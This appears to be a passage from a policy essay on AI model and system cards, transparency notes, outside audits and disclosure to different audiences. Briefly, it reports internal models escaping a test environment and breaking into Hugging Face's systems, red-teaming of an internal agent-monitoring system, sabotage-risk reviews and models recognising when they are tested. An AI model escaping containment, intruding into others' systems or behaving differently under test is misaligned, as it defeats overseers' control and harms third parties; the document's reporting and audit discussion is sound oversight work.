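**End users come second.** The researchers use "end users" for everyone a system affects, including people who never touch it. One participant, reading Google's model card for face recognition, objected that it separates the model from its uses, "which is where the harms happen". Another welcomed the attention to the accuracy gaps that *Gender Shades* had found but added that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Disaggregated evaluation can't answer this objection, because a company could close every gap between groups and still sell the service for surveillance. Meta's card for the Instagram feed gave examples of the rules that rank posts, but a third participant wanted the full list, suspecting that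 companies choose the dullest examples.

An attorney worried that polished documents for safe products would draw researchers' attention away from dangerous ones. Participants understood the motive, since a company's lawyers fear that admitting to a known harm creates liability. The participants wanted documents for unfinished models, while criticism could still change the design. They also wanted to know who had framed the problem the model was meant to solve and what the data labellers earned.

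Companies seem to be selective with investors too. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 AI-related 8-K filings, which US companies use to announce important events, and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. But this barrier has weakened among the largest AI developers since the interviews. Their most dangerous models now come with the longest cards, and OpenAI chose to publish an embarrassing result for its child-safety classifier. The criticism still applies to narrower products, such as hiring tools, for which companies have less reason to volunteer bad news.

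**Transparency may not bring change by itself.** One researcher called it the least controversial thing policymakers and campaigners can ask for, and said it was not always clear what anyone then does with the information. Another participant read a Transparency Note for Microsoft's sentiment analysis, which labels text as positive or negative, and said "those limitations are so major and yet the product is being sold". Listing a harm may even make readers care less about it, because they assume somebody has dealt with it.

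In the opening of a Transparency Note, Microsoft mentions "the choices system owners can make" that affect performance. Two participants took this as shifting responsibility to users. One would have preferred to read about the choices Microsoft had made.

Whether this last criticism holds depends on the reader. Kawakami and colleagues describe the notes as documents for affected end users, but "system owners" are more likely to be customers, such as a bank, who can set a threshold or add human review. The note may therefore be reasonable advice for the bank but useless to a client whose complaint the software has misread as praise, because the client can take neither step.

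Microsoft illustrated ambiguity with the phrase "that was awesome", which can be sincere or sarcastic. A participant in Mexico suggested instead using slang in which an insult is meant as a compliment. That would have given readers a better idea of how easily the software fails on ordinary speech.

The study took place at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI gave feedback on it. Some people refused to take part because a technology company was paying for it, so the researchers suspect that the participants were unusually sympathetic to industry efforts. If so, a less selective sample would probably have been harsher. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the study had a real decision to make, so the interviews are good evidence of what knowledgeable readers distrust, but not of how often these barriers have stopped anyone from preventing a harm. The researchers also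 interviewed people who speak for those affected by AI rather than those people themselves.

### Putting rival cards side by side

Each of the 19 participants examined one company's document. Choosing between companies is harder, as the online publication Free Systems found in September 2026 when it tried to turn model and system cards into something like Pokémon cards. For *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take nearly 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or two hours of reading, each.

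Patience or software can get a reader through a long card, but comparing cards is harder because they do different jobs. Some developers concentrate on capability benchmarks and others on safety tests or release decisions, and some report dozens of results while others report a handful. Two cards with long tables can therefore have almost no tests in common. When they do share a test, the developers may have used different subsets of the questions, different tools or different amounts of reasoning.

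Small differences are also hard to interpret. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. An evaluator would need to ask each model about 1,200 questions to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a true four-point gap at that level, if the two models got separate sets. Many benchmarks are much smaller. As models improve, their scores bunch together near the maximum, and switching to a harder test breaks the comparison with older models.

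The properties that matter most for safety are the hardest to compare across developers. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model", which compares it only with OpenAI's own models. Anthropic checks whether its models recognise when they are being tested. A developer that never checked would have a card with fewer reported problems, and a hurried reader might prefer its model for that reason.

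Free Systems' *Model Cards* site covers 28 models from nine developers and lets visitors compare them. GPT-6 Astra's card reduces 28,000 words of documentation to a capability rating of 99, some benchmark scores and a short summary. The summary mentions that the model left substantial work unfinished in tests of business processes, which a reader could not tell from the rating. The site is a good way to decide which full document to read, but a company choosing a model for its accounts department would still need to read that document.

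### Checking a card against the product

Even a perfect comparison of cards is of little use if the cards are wrong, and outsiders can check only some of what is in them. They can rerun public tests, look for contradictions and check whether figures are consistent, as with IBM's report of its computing power. These methods are fairly good at catching false statements but much worse at catching omissions.

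Outsiders cannot confirm that the model described in the card is the model on sale. A customer sends requests to a name such as "GPT-6 Astra" and cannot inspect the system that answers them. The company may have changed the weights, the hidden instructions or the filters since the tests. If a customer gets a lower score than the developer did, the cause could be one of these changes or a difference in settings. Repeating the test every week would show when performance changed but would not identify the cause.

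An outsider also cannot tell whether the company reported every test it ran. Suppose a developer tries five late versions of a model on a test of 100 questions, and each version would average 80% over many such tests. Luck alone typically moves a score by about four points in either direction, and the best of the five will average nearly 85%. If the developer reports only the best score, everything in the card is true, but the reader gets an exaggerated picture of the model's ability. Leaving out a whole test that went badly would be just as hard to detect.

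Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information seldom lets outsiders establish the precise conditions of a test, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Even sympathetic readers have to assume that the worst findings were not left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing alarming things in its 186-page report of August 2026 that it could have kept quiet. He thought somewhat better of the company as a result, provided it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". The admissions make it more plausible that Anthropic met this condition, but they cannot establish that it did.

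### What auditors could add

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to have secure access to information that is not public, so they can verify developers' safety and security claims and judge developers' practices against standards. Such an auditor could compare the tested model with the one on the company's servers, and check the card's list of tests against the company's records. The auditor could also ask the staff who ran the tests why one was missing.

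Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more access and examines the company as a whole. The two highest are not yet feasible, and only at the top level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A claim that someone has audited a model therefore means little unless it includes the level. Audit findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

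Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and stand to gain from more auditing. But they also cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier developers would face the same danger because there are only a few such developers.

The public learns much more from some outside assessments than from others. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, left out their methods or did not name them, which prevents readers from following up with them. ISED advises evaluators to always give the version and settings they tested, the uncertainty in the results and any conflict of interest, all of which a system card could include in one paragraph.

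METR's own work shows how much the terms vary. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment was likely to depend on, but METR could not publish the answers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, any company could withdraw at any time or redact its non-public information. METR pointed out a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so the report omits some interesting details without notice to readers.

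Evaluators have since begun to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

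The newest arrangement gives evaluators more freedom. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that Anthropic has given six METR staff access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Because Anthropic still decides what falls into each category, METR's right to object protects readers more than the fixed categories do. If METR disputes a redaction, readers know to be suspicious of it.

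Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They want the evaluator to control the text and to state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. That is a better model for public reporting than Illinois's audits of procedures, but it depends on companies continuing to invite the evaluators in.

### Corrections, lawsuits and purchases

The best reply to all these complaints is that publishing a document turns a company's private opinion into a public claim that other people can check, quote and perhaps enforce. This has happened, or nearly happened, in a few cases.

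The best evidence is for outside readers getting documents corrected. METR (2026) reviewed an 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. On 3 March, METR received a revised text, which it expected the public version to resemble. In a later report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, and again expected changes to the public version.

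In both cases, METR had seen material that ordinary readers could not, so these cases support outside review more than publication alone. The Fable 5 card is a stronger example of the value of publication. In it, Anthropic described hidden limits on help for rival AI developers, and it replaced those limits two days later. The timing suggests that objections from readers mattered, and readers could not have objected without the card.

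Lawsuits are more recent, and the courts have not yet decided them. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa, Arizona, Montana and five other states sued OpenAI in October 2026. The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). In November, California's attorney general also sued, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). It is unclear how far any of these cases depends on a system card rather than advertising or other public statements.

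If lawyers do start to quote the cards, companies could become more or less candid. Companies that could be sued for deception over a reassurance their own results contradict have a reason to publish the bad result and drop the reassurance. But a written record of a danger could also support a claim that the company knew of it and sold the product anyway, which is a reason not to write it down. The participants in the 2023 interviews expected company lawyers to worry about this second kind of claim. Protection for honest disclosure of test results would help, provided that it did not also excuse companies from acting on them.

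There is the least evidence that the documents affect purchases. There is no well-known case of a customer choosing or rejecting a model because of its card. This may only mean that companies rarely explain their purchases, and a hospital that quietly dropped a product after reading about its limits would leave no public trace. The download experiment on Hugging Face doesn't settle the question either. Insurance may eventually link documentation to purchases more clearly. Brundage and colleagues cite a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Two of the paper's contributors work for that company.

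### Different documents for different readers

Some of the problems come from expecting one document to serve everyone. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), draft guidance on what companies should tell investors and the public about AI, proposes a partial remedy. An annex matches eight kinds of document to six audiences, and the table gives five of the eight. "Primary" means the audience uses the document widely, "relevant" means it often does, and "limited" means some of its members may.

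| Document | Investors | Civil society, labour | Regulators | Business customers, developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Incident reports | Limited | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Voluntary AI reports | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Limited | Relevant |
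| Reports under specific laws | Limited | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Relevant | Relevant |
| Financial filings | Primary | Relevant | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |

The recommendations cover the whole company's governance, strategy, risk management, and targets. They help companies apply existing reporting standards, none of which has a section on AI, without creating new duties. An investor in the Dutch firm could learn three things that a system card would not contain: who on the board is responsible for AI, what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses such as hiring, and who pays under the firm's contracts if the tool discriminates.

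Under the guiding principle of materiality, a company should publish what could reasonably influence a reader's decision and leave out the rest, because unnecessary detail can bury what matters. This is a sensible way to shorten the 30,000-word card. However, the company is the first to judge what is material, and serious harm to a few hundred people may never affect its profits. The draft therefore also covers information about significant effects on people, society or the environment, even if they don't affect the company's finances.

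*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) makes the general case for starting with the reader. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it. They point out that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. This is hard to reconcile with the annex, where system cards are a primary document for regulators, unless regulators mostly read the other parts of the card.

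The Partnership on AI presents the table as a general analysis of who uses which documents, so it doesn't necessarily show what people need. The table marks incident reports as "limited" for civil society groups, although people who campaign against harms would presumably like a record of them. It marks voluntary reports on responsible AI as "primary" for the same groups, but participants in the 2023 interviews distrusted this kind of curated material. The table has no column for journalists or for individuals such as the rejected applicant.

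Separate documents can also contradict each other, as Microsoft's did about Cowork. When companies give more detail to the readers they trust more, the people affected by the system tend to get the least. ISED suggests three levels of detail, much like the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers. Such levels work well for restricting instructions on how to break a model's safeguards, but they don't justify withholding error rates from the people those errors affect.

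A one-page version for the applicant could give the tool's name and version number, what it contributed to the decision, how often it is wrong about people in her age group, and how to ask for a person to review the decision. The firm will have to measure those error rates for the regulator anyway, so most of the extra work would be connecting them to her application and writing them in plain Dutch.
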